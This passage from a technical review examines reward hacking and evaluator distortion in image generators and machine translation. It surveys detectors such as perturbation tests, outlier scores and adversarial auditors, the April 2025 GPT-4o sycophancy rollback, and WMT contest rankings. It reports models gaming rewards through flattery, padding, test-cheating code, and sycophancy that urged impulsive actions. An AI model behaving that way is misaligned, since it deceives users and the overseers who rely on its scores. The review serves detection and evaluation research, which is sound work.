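1. Collect translations from a system that did not use the affected metric, in this case COMET, and score them with COMET and several other metrics.
2. Train a model to predict each translation's COMET score from its scores on the other metrics. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.
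3. For the systems under evaluation, replace the actual COMET score with the predicted one.

Suppose ordinary translations with certain scores on the other metrics average 84 on COMET. If a COMET-selected translation has those same scores but gets 88 on COMET, the method replaces the 88 with 84.

They tested the correction on human-rated translations from the 2024 contest, which covered 11 language pairs and included a system that used COMET to choose its outputs. They compared this system with each of the others and measured soft pairwise accuracy. For two systems, this is 1 minus the absolute difference between two p-values, one from a test of whether people rate the first system higher and the other from a test of whether the metric scores it higher. It is high when the human ratings and the metric scores favour the same system with similar statistical confidence.

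| Metric | All systems | High-quality systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| COMET, corrected | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |
| MetricX (neural) | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| xCOMET (neural) | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| chrF (lexical) | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |

Across all systems, the correction made practically no difference, though it helped a little among the strongest ones, where COMET was least accurate. More surprisingly, MetricX and xCOMET, which were not used to choose the outputs, agreed with people slightly less than COMET did, so switching to either would not have improved the evaluation.

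One version of the correction did much better, with an accuracy of 0.866 across all systems. It used only metrics that compare a translation with a reference, and learned from the outputs of all the other systems in the contest. But this was the best of 18 versions tested against the same human ratings, so the figure is probably too high.

The correction assumes that researchers know which metric a system used and have outputs from systems that did not use it. It also assumes that, if nobody had optimised for COMET, the metrics would be related in the same way for the affected system as for the others. The most doubtful assumption is that the other metrics are mostly unaffected, since Pombal and colleagues' results show that related metrics are distorted too. Pombal and colleagues hope a varied set of metrics will dilute the distortions. The corrected score would still include any error that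 all the metrics share, and it would leave out any real improvement that only COMET can detect.

The equivalent for images would be to learn how HPS relates to other rewards on the baseline's images, then use that relationship to predict HPS for the tuned model's images. This would lower the score of an over-saturated picture only if the other rewards did not also overrate it.

### Choosing the best output for one prompt

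Even without any optimisation, an evaluator can look accurate overall and still be poor at comparing two outputs for the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 rate four answers to each of 5,000 user prompts on a 0–100 scale, and compared the ratings with reference scores released with the data. The correlation was 0.47 overall, but 0.27 after each prompt's average was subtracted from both sets of scores.

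The overall figure is higher because some prompts get better answers from every model, and both the judge and the reference scores reflect this. It can be split into two parts:

r = r_between · √(B_J · B_R) + r_within · √(W_J · W_R),

where B is the share of the variance that lies between prompts, W is the share within prompts, and the subscripts J and R stand for the judge and the reference. Landesberg reports within-prompt shares of 26% for the judge and 19% for the reference. The second term is therefore 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or about 0.06. The other 0.41 comes from differences between prompts, which are of no use for choosing between answers to the same one.

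Choosing the answer that GPT-5 rated highest out of four gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have given. This method found the best answer 31.6% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Ties were part of the problem, because GPT-5 used only about 20 different ratings and rated both answers the same in 67% of pairs.

Asking GPT-5 directly which of two answers was better reduced ties on 7,000 pairs from 60% to 4%, and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. But when Landesberg fixed the computing budget for choosing among four answers, comparing every pair did worse than rating each answer separately.

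Easy comparisons can hide this weakness. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling similar answers apart. ICT and HP's perfect scores on the third image may raise their average accuracy in the same way. The joint rates compare two outputs for the same prompt, which are often similar, so accuracy on similar outputs matters most.

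A judge's ratings can also correlate highly with human ratings while being consistently too high or too low. If a judge rates every answer exactly one point higher than people do, the correlation is perfect but none of the ratings match. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) therefore required judges to pass a second test based on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Of 54 AI judges, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human ratings, but only 27 of those also reached the top tier for agreement.

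Landesberg's reference scores are imperfect measures of quality, and the experiment used a fixed judge without training any model against it. Overall agreement can still be the right measure for other purposes, such as comparing two models' average quality across many prompts.

### Reward models and metrics as one kind of tool

*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that reward models and evaluation metrics are essentially the same kind of tool. Both score outputs in a way meant to match human judgement, and both can pick up misleading patterns. The main difference is that developers use reward models to improve a model and metrics to measure it. Yet the two research communities rarely cite each other and often rediscover the same problems.

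Two small experiments illustrate the drawbacks of this separation. The first used difficult translation pairs from a benchmark for reward models. CometKiwi, a three-year-old metric with 550 million parameters, picked the better English-to-Chinese translation 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. It also beat GPT-4o on English to German, but was well behind on translations into English. The benchmark's original comparison did not include any translation metrics.

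In the second experiment, language models judged whether the source article supported a summary. Their judgments matched human labels 70–74% of the time and correlated less well with those labels than a metric trained for the task did. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other on 89% of summaries, while human raters agreed on 73%. Gehrmann takes this as a sign that the two models rely on similar features of the text, in which case they probably share errors too.

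Gehrmann still recommends keeping the tools used for training separate from those used for evaluation, because a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target (Goodhart's law). If reward models and metrics are the same kind of tool, whether an evaluator is "held out" depends on how developers have used it so far. It becomes less held out each time they use its scores to choose a checkpoint or adjust a setting.

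### When reward models are useful evaluators

The most obvious reason to use reward models despite these problems is that they are cheap enough to score every image from every checkpoint, which would be impractical with human raters and expensive with the largest AI models. *RationalRewards* (2026) describes an eight-billion-parameter reward model that predicts preferences between images nearly as well as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training on human choices can also make a reward model more accurate than a general-purpose model. According to *AutoRubric-T2I*, AI judges that work from instructions alone can be up to 10% less accurate than trained reward models on the preference data behind HPS and PickScore.

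A fixed reward model also normally gives the same image the same score every time, while people sometimes vote differently on identical images. This consistency makes small average changes in score easier to detect, but it doesn't correct systematic errors.

Reward models' scores are most trustworthy for models that nobody has optimised for those scores or for closely related rewards. The translation results suggest that light use of a metric is often safe too. Selecting training data with CometKiwi improved every metric tested, and using it to choose among many candidates produced translations that people rated much higher. But the Icelandic results show that choosing among candidates can go wrong when most of them are poor.

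An evaluator is more likely to misjudge images after a model has trained on a reward for a long time, because the model's outputs may no longer resemble those used to measure the evaluator's accuracy. Developers can repeat Hong and colleagues' test on the tuned model's own images by having people find a clean and a flawed image for each of about 200 prompts. This many pairs is enough to distinguish a 70%-accurate evaluator from one that is guessing.

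## Detectors that need no quality labels

Testing an evaluator on the tuned model's own images requires people to label them. Several methods instead detect signs of hacking without measuring quality. These signs include shifts in the distribution of scores, damage that resembles earlier failures, gains that vanish when the format changes, and outputs with unusual internal representations in the reward model. Scores alone cannot expose an error that all the evaluators share, so each method needs an assumption about what hacking looks like.

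A detector's recall is the share of hacked outputs it flags, and its precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Its false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable outputs it flags.

### Statistics of the scores

The easiest approach is to track how the reward scores change. Ba and colleagues tested the mean, the standard deviation and the KL divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero if they are identical. They computed all three for the single-prompt test in which human experts saw hacking from step 200 and attributed it to HPS. The table gives each reward's KL divergence from a reference distribution.

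| Reward | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICT | 6.0 | 13.9 | 5.9 | 8.0 | 9.6 |
| CLIP | 5.5 | 19.4 | 5.0 | 13.2 | 18.1 |
| HPS | 9.2 | 20.0 | 5.3 | 13.1 | 19.6 |
| HP | 4.8 | 14.2 | 6.2 | 11.0 | 11.3 |

At step 200 the divergence more than doubled for all four rewards, so it revealed a change but not which reward was responsible. HPS had the highest divergence by a small margin, and CLIP had the largest increase.

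The divergence then fell at step 300, although the experts saw hacking from step 200 on. An alarm set at 12 would have gone off at step 200 and stopped at step 300. However, the dip may be a mistake. Ba and colleagues also compared three prompts at step 300, and the four values for one of them match those given here for step 400, cut to two decimals.

In the run reported by Ba and colleagues, the mean CLIP score fell at every checkpoint, by 45% in total between steps 100 and 500, and the spread of the scores shrank by almost half. Ba and colleagues nonetheless saw no clear abnormal pattern in the means or standard deviations when the hacking began. If the 50 images at each checkpoint are independent, the drop in the mean was about 2.4 standard errors at step 200 and about nine at step 300. A simple alarm on the CLIP mean would have flagged this run at step 200 or soon after.

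It would not have pointed to HPS, whose mean also fell. A developer looking for an inflated reward would probably have blamed ICT because it rose the most, although ICT typically does the least damage.

Ba and colleagues also object that scores depend heavily on the prompt. At step 300, the mean CLIP score ranged from 0.14 to 0.30 across the three prompts, so averages over training batches with different prompts are noisy. Developers can avoid this by using the same prompts at every checkpoint. A harder problem is that CLIP tends to give detailed images lower scores, so a falling score does not always mean damage. All these figures come from a run that went wrong, and estimating how often a given threshold would raise a false alarm requires the same statistics from a healthy run.

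### A vision-language model that knows the typical damage

Ba and colleagues instead relied on their regular check by GPT-4o, a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images). They had noticed that each reward damages images in its own way, and that the damage looks much the same across training methods. They collected images with early, mild damage from each reward and had the model describe them:

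- CLIP makes textures pixelated and blurs detail.
- HPS over-saturates colours, distorts sharpness and adds vertical stripes.
- HP produces faults along edges and over-saturated colour transitions.
- ICT does the least damage, making colours overly smooth and pictures flat.

During training, the model compares the current images with these descriptions, an image from the baseline, and an example of each reward's damage. Each check takes about 12 seconds and costs 1.5 cents.

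GPT-4o agreed with human experts' labels on 90.5% of 200 samples, Qwen3-VL-32B on 87.5% and GLM-4.5V on 84.0%. The margins of error are four to five percentage points, so GPT-4o and Qwen are not clearly different.

These figures are hard to interpret because Ba and colleagues do not say how many of the 200 samples were damaged. If 160 were, a detector that always reported damage would agree with the experts 80% of the time. They also do not give a false-alarm rate or say whether the detector had to name the right reward to count as agreeing with the experts.

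It is unclear whether the detector can catch kinds of damage it has not been shown. Its instructions cover any sign of breakdown, so it might detect a new fault, but it can attribute that fault only to one of the four rewards. None of the four descriptions mentions warped objects or extra limbs, the faults that Hong and colleagues found in all their training runs. A loss of variety would be even harder to detect.

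A direct test would remove one reward's examples and descriptions, then measure how often the model still detects that reward's damage. Until someone does this, the agreement figures apply only to familiar damage. Before adding a new reward, developers must also train a generator on it until the images start to break down.

### Perturbation tests

Another approach is to change something that should not affect quality and see whether the score survives. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, applied this idea to text. For an answer y with score J(y) from an AI judge, their test has three steps:

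1. Reformat the answer in five ways, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headers, while keeping its meaning and approximate length.
2. Reword the answer in five ways, by paraphrasing it or extracting the key information, while keeping its format.
3. Score all ten versions and compare the average losses.

The calculation is

Δ_format = J(y) − average score of the reformatted versions

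Δ_content = J(y) − average score of the reworded versions

G = Δ_format / (Δ_format + Δ_content + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The test flags an answer if G is above 0.6. Suppose an answer scores 8, its reformatted versions average 6 and its reworded versions average 7.5. G is then 2/2.5 = 0.8, so the test flags it.

The formula ignores the size of the losses, so losses of 0.02 and 0.01 give a G of 0.67 and a flag even though the format hardly matters. G can also fall outside the range of 0 to 1 that Akter and colleagues give for it. In their own example of format exploitation, the two losses are 0.31 and −0.12, which makes G about 1.6. Their automatic checks also accept a reworded answer only if it keeps the original meaning, so Δ_content measures the judge's sensitivity to wording rather than to what the answer says.

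They also offer a proof that a high G means the judge overrates the answer. If H is the human rating and τ the threshold, their result, apart from small error terms, is

J − H ≥ τ/(1 − τ) · Δ_content.

The proof leaves out the judge's error on the reformatted answer, which can be negative. Suppose people score an answer 8 in any format or wording, while the judge scores it 7 as written, 5 after reformatting and 6 after rewording. G is 0.67, so the formula implies that the judge overrates the answer by at least 1.5 points, but the judge actually underrates it by 1. The test can show that a judge is sensitive to format, but not that its score is too high.

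#### How well it detects hacking

Akter and colleagues tested the method on 1,200 pairs of responses from four tasks, each labelled by three people. They combined it with one detector that tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings, and another that looks for invalid reasoning. Across all the tasks, precision was 71.7% and recall 75.2%, so about 28 of every 100 flags were wrong. The abstract gives higher figures, 74.2% precision and 78.6% recall, which match the results for summaries judged by GPT-4.

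Removing the perturbation test moderately lowered F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, from 0.734 to 0.694. A detector that used only the answer's length scored 0.534.

The false alarm rate depended on how carefully the rewritten versions preserved meaning. It was 6.2% with the standard checks and 14.8% with looser ones. Stricter checks cut it to 3.1%, but recall fell to 71.3%.

The test is much weaker against hacking that doesn't depend on format, because changing the format removes neither the fault nor the score it earns. On its own, the test caught 76% of format-dependent cases, but only 14% of confident falsehoods, 12% of cases where the model just agreed with the user, and 18% of invented citations.

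The correlation tracker caught 67–71% of these harder cases, but it needs human ratings. Akter and colleagues say their system needs no human labels after an initial calibration, with optional audits later. However, checking whether the judge still agrees with people on the tuned model's outputs requires people to rate those outputs. The tracker's reported warnings also came at checkpoints 3 and 4, although the protocol reserves the first five checkpoints for calibration with human labels.

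Akter and colleagues also used human-labelled examples to set the threshold, choosing 0.6 to maximise F1. They tried a version without labels that flags any answer whose G exceeds the 90th percentile of recent values, and its F1 was almost as high, at 0.726. But if nothing changes during training, this version still flags about a tenth of all outputs, whether or not they are hacked.

The corresponding system for games and robot simulations, where a perturbation might slightly change the physics, reached 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall. Some of its detectors compared the reward with the true objective, which is not possible for images.

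#### What an image version would look like

Akter and colleagues did not test images. For images, one might reduce the colour saturation slightly and check whether a gain on HPS survives. If it doesn't, the gain came from colour, but someone would still have to decide whether the extra colour was an improvement.

Such a test could be more useful with several rewards. If toning down the colour removed the gains on all four rewards, it would be clear that those gains were not four independent signs of better quality, which JDR alone cannot show.

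### Outliers inside a reward model

Before a reward model scores an answer, it turns the answer into a list of numbers called an internal representation. The representation contains more information than the score, so two answers with equal scores can have very different representations. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) used these representations to look for hacked answers from language models.

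The reward model InfoRM has an information bottleneck, so its training favours a compact representation that predicts human preferences and discards other details of the answer. Hacked answers tended to lie far from the baseline's answers in this representation, while the trained model's other answers stayed close.

Miao and colleagues measure how far an answer lies from the baseline's with the squared Mahalanobis distance,

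D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ),

where s is the answer's representation, μ is the average representation of the baseline's answers, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how widely they spread in each direction. Distance therefore counts for more in directions where the baseline varies little. Suppose a representation has just two uncorrelated numbers, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. An answer that is one unit from the average on the first number has a D² of 1, but an answer that is one unit away on the second has a D² of 100.

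If the baseline's representations follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability p that a baseline answer would lie at least as far out. For representations of two numbers, p = exp(−D²/2), which is 0.61 for the first answer and practically zero for the second. The method flags answers with p below 0.01, and the flagged share is the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP).

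In theory, an unchanged model would have a MOP of 1%. But Miao and colleagues filter out extreme representations to make the distribution closer to normal. If that filter removes the baseline's own outliers, the estimated spread is too narrow and new baseline answers are flagged more often. Developers can measure an unchanged model's actual MOP by running the test on a fresh set of baseline answers.

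Across four language models, MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply for ordinary reward models as more outliers appeared. To check that the outliers were hacked answers, Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 label answers that were overly cautious, off-target, wordy or repetitive. The agreement between the outliers and GPT-4's labels is encouraging, and they found the same pattern across 15 datasets. But the labels cover only known kinds of hacking, and GPT-4 may miss others.

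The method assumes that hacking makes answers unusual. Real improvement can also make answers unusual, for instance if a model learns a good style that the baseline never used. A model could also hack the reward without producing any outliers, by doing something more often that the baseline did only occasionally.

Miao and colleagues also used the Mahalanobis distance as a penalty during training, and the resulting models had very low MOP. This is weak evidence that they hacked less, because the penalty directly discourages what MOP measures (another case of metric interference). GPT-4 also preferred these models' answers to those of models trained without the penalty, which is better evidence, though still from an AI judge.

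The biggest obstacle to using the method for image generation is that it depends on the bottleneck. In a standard reward model, outliers were scattered and did not reliably correspond to hacked answers, so the method may not work on the existing versions of HPS or PickScore.

### Adversarial auditing and reconstructed rewards

Two methods from February 2026 learn to recognize hacking from examples. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two models against each other. The "hacker" is a language model trained to get high scores from a fixed reward model while avoiding detection. The "auditor" is a classifier that uses the reward model's internal representation to estimate whether an answer is genuine.

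The auditor's genuine examples are answers that people preferred, which the researchers also checked against the ground truth for each task. Its examples of hacking come from the hacker, but some of the hacker's high-scoring answers may be good. The researchers therefore select them with the score

S = (1 − C) · G.

G here measures how far the answer's reward exceeds that of the human-preferred answer, and is unrelated to the G in the perturbation test. C measures how closely the answer's representation follows the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one. S is high when an answer outscores the preferred one for reasons that seem unrelated to the human choice.

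The evaluation covered flattery, needless length and code that passes its tests by cheating. Among answers with high rewards, the reward model gave genuine answers an average score of 0.91 and hacked ones 0.89, while the auditor gave them 0.89 and 0.21. The auditor's false-alarm rates were 4.4–6.8%, and it missed 5.2–8.6% of hacked answers.

Beigi and colleagues also report weaker results for the auditor, with an AUC of 0.79 for length and 0.84 for code. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random hacked answer as more suspicious than a random genuine one, and guessing gives 0.5. But a detector with the reported error rates must have an AUC of at least 0.89 on both, so the two sets of figures cannot come from the same test data.

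The auditor was also less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of hacking. Training it on flattery and testing it on length, or the reverse, gave an AUC of 0.75–0.77. When only the training or only the test involved code, the AUC was just 0.55–0.62. With the hacker, people don't have to invent every exploit themselves, but the auditor still mostly detects the kinds it was trained on.

The other method works after training and without access to the original reward model. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. For each prompt, a network compares one answer from the tuned model with four from the baseline and learns to score the tuned model's answer highest. The reconstructed reward is therefore high for whatever training made more common, good or bad.

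To separate the two, the method splits the reconstructed reward into many small features. It then picks out those whose contribution to the scores of known hacked answers is more than two standard deviations above normal. This takes about 100 to 500 labelled examples of the kind of hacking to be detected. The resulting detector had an AUC of 0.86–0.91 on three kinds of hacking, compared with 0.68–0.72 for the original reward score.

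### False alarms, labels and several rewards

The table compares the methods on the points that matter most for image generators with several rewards.

| Method | False alarms | Information about known failures | Human labels | Rewards in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score statistics | No rate reported | None | Experts dated the hacking | Four together |
| Vision-language model | No rate reported | Examples for each reward | Experts labelled the test samples | Four together |
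| Perturbation test, with two other detectors | 6.2% | Features chosen in advance | Threshold and correlation tracker | One judge at a time |
| Outliers in InfoRM | 1% in theory | None for the alarm itself | Preferences used to train InfoRM | One at a time |
| Adversarial auditor | 4.4–6.8% | Exploits that the hacker finds | Preferences for the genuine examples | One at a time |
| Reconstructed reward | AUC only | Labelled hacked answers | 100–500 examples | One at a time |

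The false-alarm rates were measured on different outputs, so comparing them doesn't show which detector is best. Even with a low false-alarm rate, most flags can be wrong when hacking is rare. For a detector with a recall of 78.6% and a false-alarm rate of 6.2%, about 76% of flags are correct if a fifth of outputs are hacked, but only about 21% are correct if 2% are hacked. Hacking is likely to be rare early in training, when a warning would be most useful.

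Developers can partly correct for a detector's false alarms by also running it on the baseline's outputs for the same prompts. If it flags 6% of those and 15% of the tuned model's, the difference is more informative than either figure. But the false-alarm rate can change during training, for example if the model learns a harmless but unusual style.

Few of these methods avoid human judgement altogether. The perturbation system and the reconstructed reward need labels for which outputs are hacked. The auditor needs human preferences, and its developers also used ground truth that open-ended tasks lack. Outlier detection comes closest to working without labels, since its cutoff is a standard statistical convention, but its reward model learned from human preferences. Score statistics need no labels to compute, but someone has to decide how large a shift counts as hacking.

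Only Ba and colleagues tested detectors while training on several rewards together. IR³ comes closest among the other studies because one of the five reward models it reconstructed, ArmoRM, combines several objectives in one score. ArmoRM's reconstruction was the least accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.81 compared with 0.86–0.89 for the others, but one model is too few to show that combined rewards are harder to reconstruct.

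With several rewards, developers also need a detector to help them decide what to change. Ba and colleagues' system removes the reward that seems most responsible, which works if the damage has a single source. But their descriptions of HPS and HP both include over-saturated colour. If both rewards encourage it, removing HPS may slow the damage without stopping it.

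## What released and submitted systems have shown

Researchers tested the detectors and evaluators above in studies designed for that purpose. Commercial releases and open contests provide another kind of evidence, because developers optimise for the scores they have and other people then use or rate the results.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a language model used in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on April 27, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the problem. It began restoring the previous version the next day and finished about 24 hours later. OpenAI gave this account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025).

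OpenAI trains the model by reinforcement learning with several weighted reward signals, including ones for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

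Suppose, as a simplified example, that the primary signal scores an honest reply 2 points above a flattering one, and that each of three changes adds 0.8 points to the flattering reply's score. The honest reply still leads by 1.2 points with any one change and by 0.4 with any two. With all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.4, a reversal that testing each change separately would not reveal.

OpenAI had four kinds of checks before release:

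| Check | What it covered | Result | Why it did not stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good | No release test tracked sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide | No problem reported | Flattering an ordinary user was outside their main focus |
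| Expert spot checks | How the model feels in use | Some testers felt it was slightly off | Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the other results |
| A/B test with a small share of users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it | Users can favour agreeable answers |

The A/B test was weaker confirmation than it seemed because OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data as the new reward signal. If training taught the model to earn more approval through flattery, the test would show an improvement. This would be another case of metric interference, this time with people supplying the ratings.

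The spot checks came closest to catching the problem, and OpenAI now says it should have paid them more attention. But it doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine, so it is hard to know how much weight their vague impressions deserved at the time.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give interactive testing more weight and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before launch. OpenAI made these commitments within days of the rollback, so the account contains no evidence of how well they worked.

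OpenAI's account also does not establish how much each change contributed. OpenAI called it an early assessment and published no reward weights, scores or results from retraining without the thumbs signal. Separating the effects of three changes and their interactions would take eight versions of the model, one for each combination, and preferably several training runs of each. The account makes it plausible that a new reward can undermine an old one, but other explanations fit the same events. Because users noticed this failure quickly, it provides little evidence of how common less visible failures are.

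The joint rates might not have revealed the sycophancy, because flattering answers that gained on the thumbs signal and lost on the primary signal would count as mixed outcomes. A test written specifically for sycophancy would have had a better chance of detecting it.

### Automatic and human rankings in translation contests

The yearly contest at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) provides more systematic evidence. Teams translate the same unseen texts into various languages. In 2024 and 2025, the organisers ranked all the systems with automatic metrics, then had people rate a selection of them. For most language pairs, annotators marked errors and scored each passage from 0 to 100.

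Many teams use metrics to build their systems. In 2025, 11 of the 36 teams reported using minimum Bayes risk decoding, the method Pombal and colleagues used to choose among candidate translations. Nine mentioned separate use of quality estimation, which scores a translation without a reference.

The contest's automatic ranking, AutoRank, combines several metrics. The best system scores 1, and the worst gets a score equal to the number of systems. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, describe a version that averaged two metrics, MetricX and CometKiwi. They chose metrics built on different models to reduce the influence of either one's biases.

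Unbabel-Tower70B came first on AutoRank for all 11 language pairs, with a value of 1.0 each time, so it had the best or very nearly the best score on both metrics. But human raters gave it the outright top score among machine systems for only one pair, English–Czech. Its average position in the human scores was about third.

The organisers count the system as a winner for eight language pairs because they group systems they cannot clearly separate statistically. For English–Japanese, it was in the winning group although five machine systems had higher scores. They think it did better on automatic metrics because it had used COMET, which belongs to the same family as CometKiwi, to choose its translations. In this case, leading on two deliberately different metrics was good evidence that the system was strong, but not that it was the best.

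### A broader set of metrics in 2025

For 2025, the organisers expanded AutoRank to five scores. These came from a newer version of MetricX, the same CometKiwi model as in 2024, a related metric called XCOMET, and two AI judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A, which both used a prompt called GEMBA-ESA (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). The organisers hoped the judges would reduce the advantage of systems that use a metric to choose among candidate translations, but some teams had used GEMBA-ESA itself as a reward.

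Shy-hunyuan-MT, a model with seven billion parameters, was trained by reinforcement learning on scores from a larger version of XCOMET and on GEMBA scores from another AI judge, DeepSeek V3. Three of the five scores in AutoRank were therefore closely related to its training rewards. The model came first on AutoRank for 15 of the 16 language pairs that people rated. In the human ratings, it came first among machine systems for only one of those 15, English–Korean, and its median rank was fourth.

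It was still a very good system for its size. People rated it above GPT-4.1 and the far larger DeepSeek V3 for English–Czech, and it was the best small open model for 10 language pairs. The metrics overstated its lead, but these results don't suggest that training on those metrics made it worse overall.

Egyptian Arabic was a much more serious failure. The table shows some of the systems that people rated.

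| System | AutoRank (lower is better) | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Wenyiil | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Algharb | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| GemTrans | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8 | 60.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.7 | 77.0 |
| Command A | 8.6 | 74.0 |

The four systems with the best automatic ranks all received scores below 4 out of 100 from human raters. Kocmi and colleagues report that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect. Quality-estimation metrics usually receive no information about the intended language, so they would probably miss this. But the combined ranking was badly wrong even though the prompt for the AI judges named the target language and two other metrics compared the output with a human translation.

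Optimisation can't fully explain the mistake, because some ordinary systems with poor automatic ranks also made it. AutoRank was insensitive to dialect, which could affect any system, and tuning a model to raise similar metrics would not correct this.

Averaging the five metrics also hid a lot of disagreement between them. The organisers ranked the systems' translations of each paragraph separately on every metric and divided each ranking into tenths. For 24% of the translations, the highest and lowest placements were at least six tenths apart.

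### The same model before and after tuning

The 2025 results include human ratings, for eight language pairs, of two versions of one language model: Command A, whose translations the organisers collected, and CommandA-WMT, an entry adapted for translation. The adaptation included preference training, reasoning and minimum Bayes risk decoding. Comparing these versions is a closer test of tuning than comparing different teams' systems, which cannot show what tuning did to any one of them. The organisers did not make this comparison.

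| Language pair | AutoRank, original | AutoRank, adapted | Human score, original | Human score, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 8.8 | 3.6 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| English–Ukrainian | 7.4 | 3.9 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| English–Italian | 8.4 | 2.6 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 4.6 | 1.3 | 86.4 | 88.7 |
| English–Korean | 6.0 | 2.9 | −4.7 | −4.3 |
| English–Maasai | 7.9 | 6.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
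| Czech–German | 4.8 | 2.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 | 4.1 | 74.0 | 34.6 |

(Korean scores use a system that subtracts points for errors, so zero is best.)

AutoRank improved for all eight language pairs, and the human score improved for six, although the Maasai translations were almost unusable either way. The human score fell slightly for Czech–German and by more than half for Egyptian Arabic. The size of the AutoRank improvement did not reveal the drop for Egyptian Arabic, where it was 4.5, compared with 5.2 for Czech, which had the largest gain in human score.

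For English–Italian, the entry Laniqo adapted the small model EuroLLM-9B and chose its outputs with minimum Bayes risk decoding and quality estimation. Its AutoRank was better than that of the EuroLLM-9B translations the organisers collected (7.6 against 15.2, where lower is better), but its human score was worse (53.4 against 56.6). The organisers used a generic prompt that may have put EuroLLM-9B at a disadvantage, which makes Laniqo's lower human score more surprising.

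### Limits of the comparison

The contests resemble a natural experiment on the effects of optimising against a metric. Some teams chose to do this and others did not, all translated the same texts, and people rated the results. However, nobody assigned teams to the two groups at random, and the teams that used metrics also differed from the others in their models, training data and other methods.

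Among the machine systems that people rated for English–Japanese translation, In2x ranked second on AutoRank but twelfth in the human scores, while Algharb ranked seventh on AutoRank but second in the human scores. Both teams used minimum Bayes risk decoding. Its effect may depend on the metric and the candidate translations, or other differences between the systems may matter more.

A system ranked first is also likely to drop somewhat without any hacking, because the winner on an imperfect measure tends to be overrated, as in best-of-n sampling. Random errors alone are unlikely to put the same system first for 15 language pairs, but metrics could consistently favour its style even if nobody had trained it on them.

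In 2025, AutoRank covered the full test set, while people rated about half of it, chosen because the systems' translations differed most there. The organisers also used AutoRank to choose which systems people would rate, normally about 18 per language pair. A system that the metrics badly underrated might never have reached the annotators, so the published human scores can reveal overrated systems more easily than underrated ones.

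Human scores also contain errors. The correlation between annotators on a shared set of passages ranged from 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, and was only 0.28 for Japanese. This makes the Egyptian result much more convincing than small differences in the Japanese ranking. For Serbian, a translation researcher re-rated nine sets of translations on 40 documents. Claude 4's score fell from 85.9 to 63.2, while Shy-hunyuan-MT's barely changed, from 86.4 to 85.8.

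### How the organisers responded

The organisers had expected some of these discrepancies. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warned that its automatic results might favour systems that use metrics to choose among candidate translations, and said that the human ranking would replace these results. That would not fully solve the problem, because AutoRank still determined which systems people rated.

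For the 2026 contest, WMT (2026) announced that people would evaluate all submitted systems, except obvious failures and possibly some of the weakest if there were too many, and that there would be no preliminary automatic ranking. To make the human evaluation affordable, the organisers planned dynamic sampling, which adjusts what people rate as the evaluation proceeds. They appear to have followed this plan, since the title of the 2026 findings paper, cited in *Hy-MT3* (2026), describes "contrastive dynamic human evaluation at scale".

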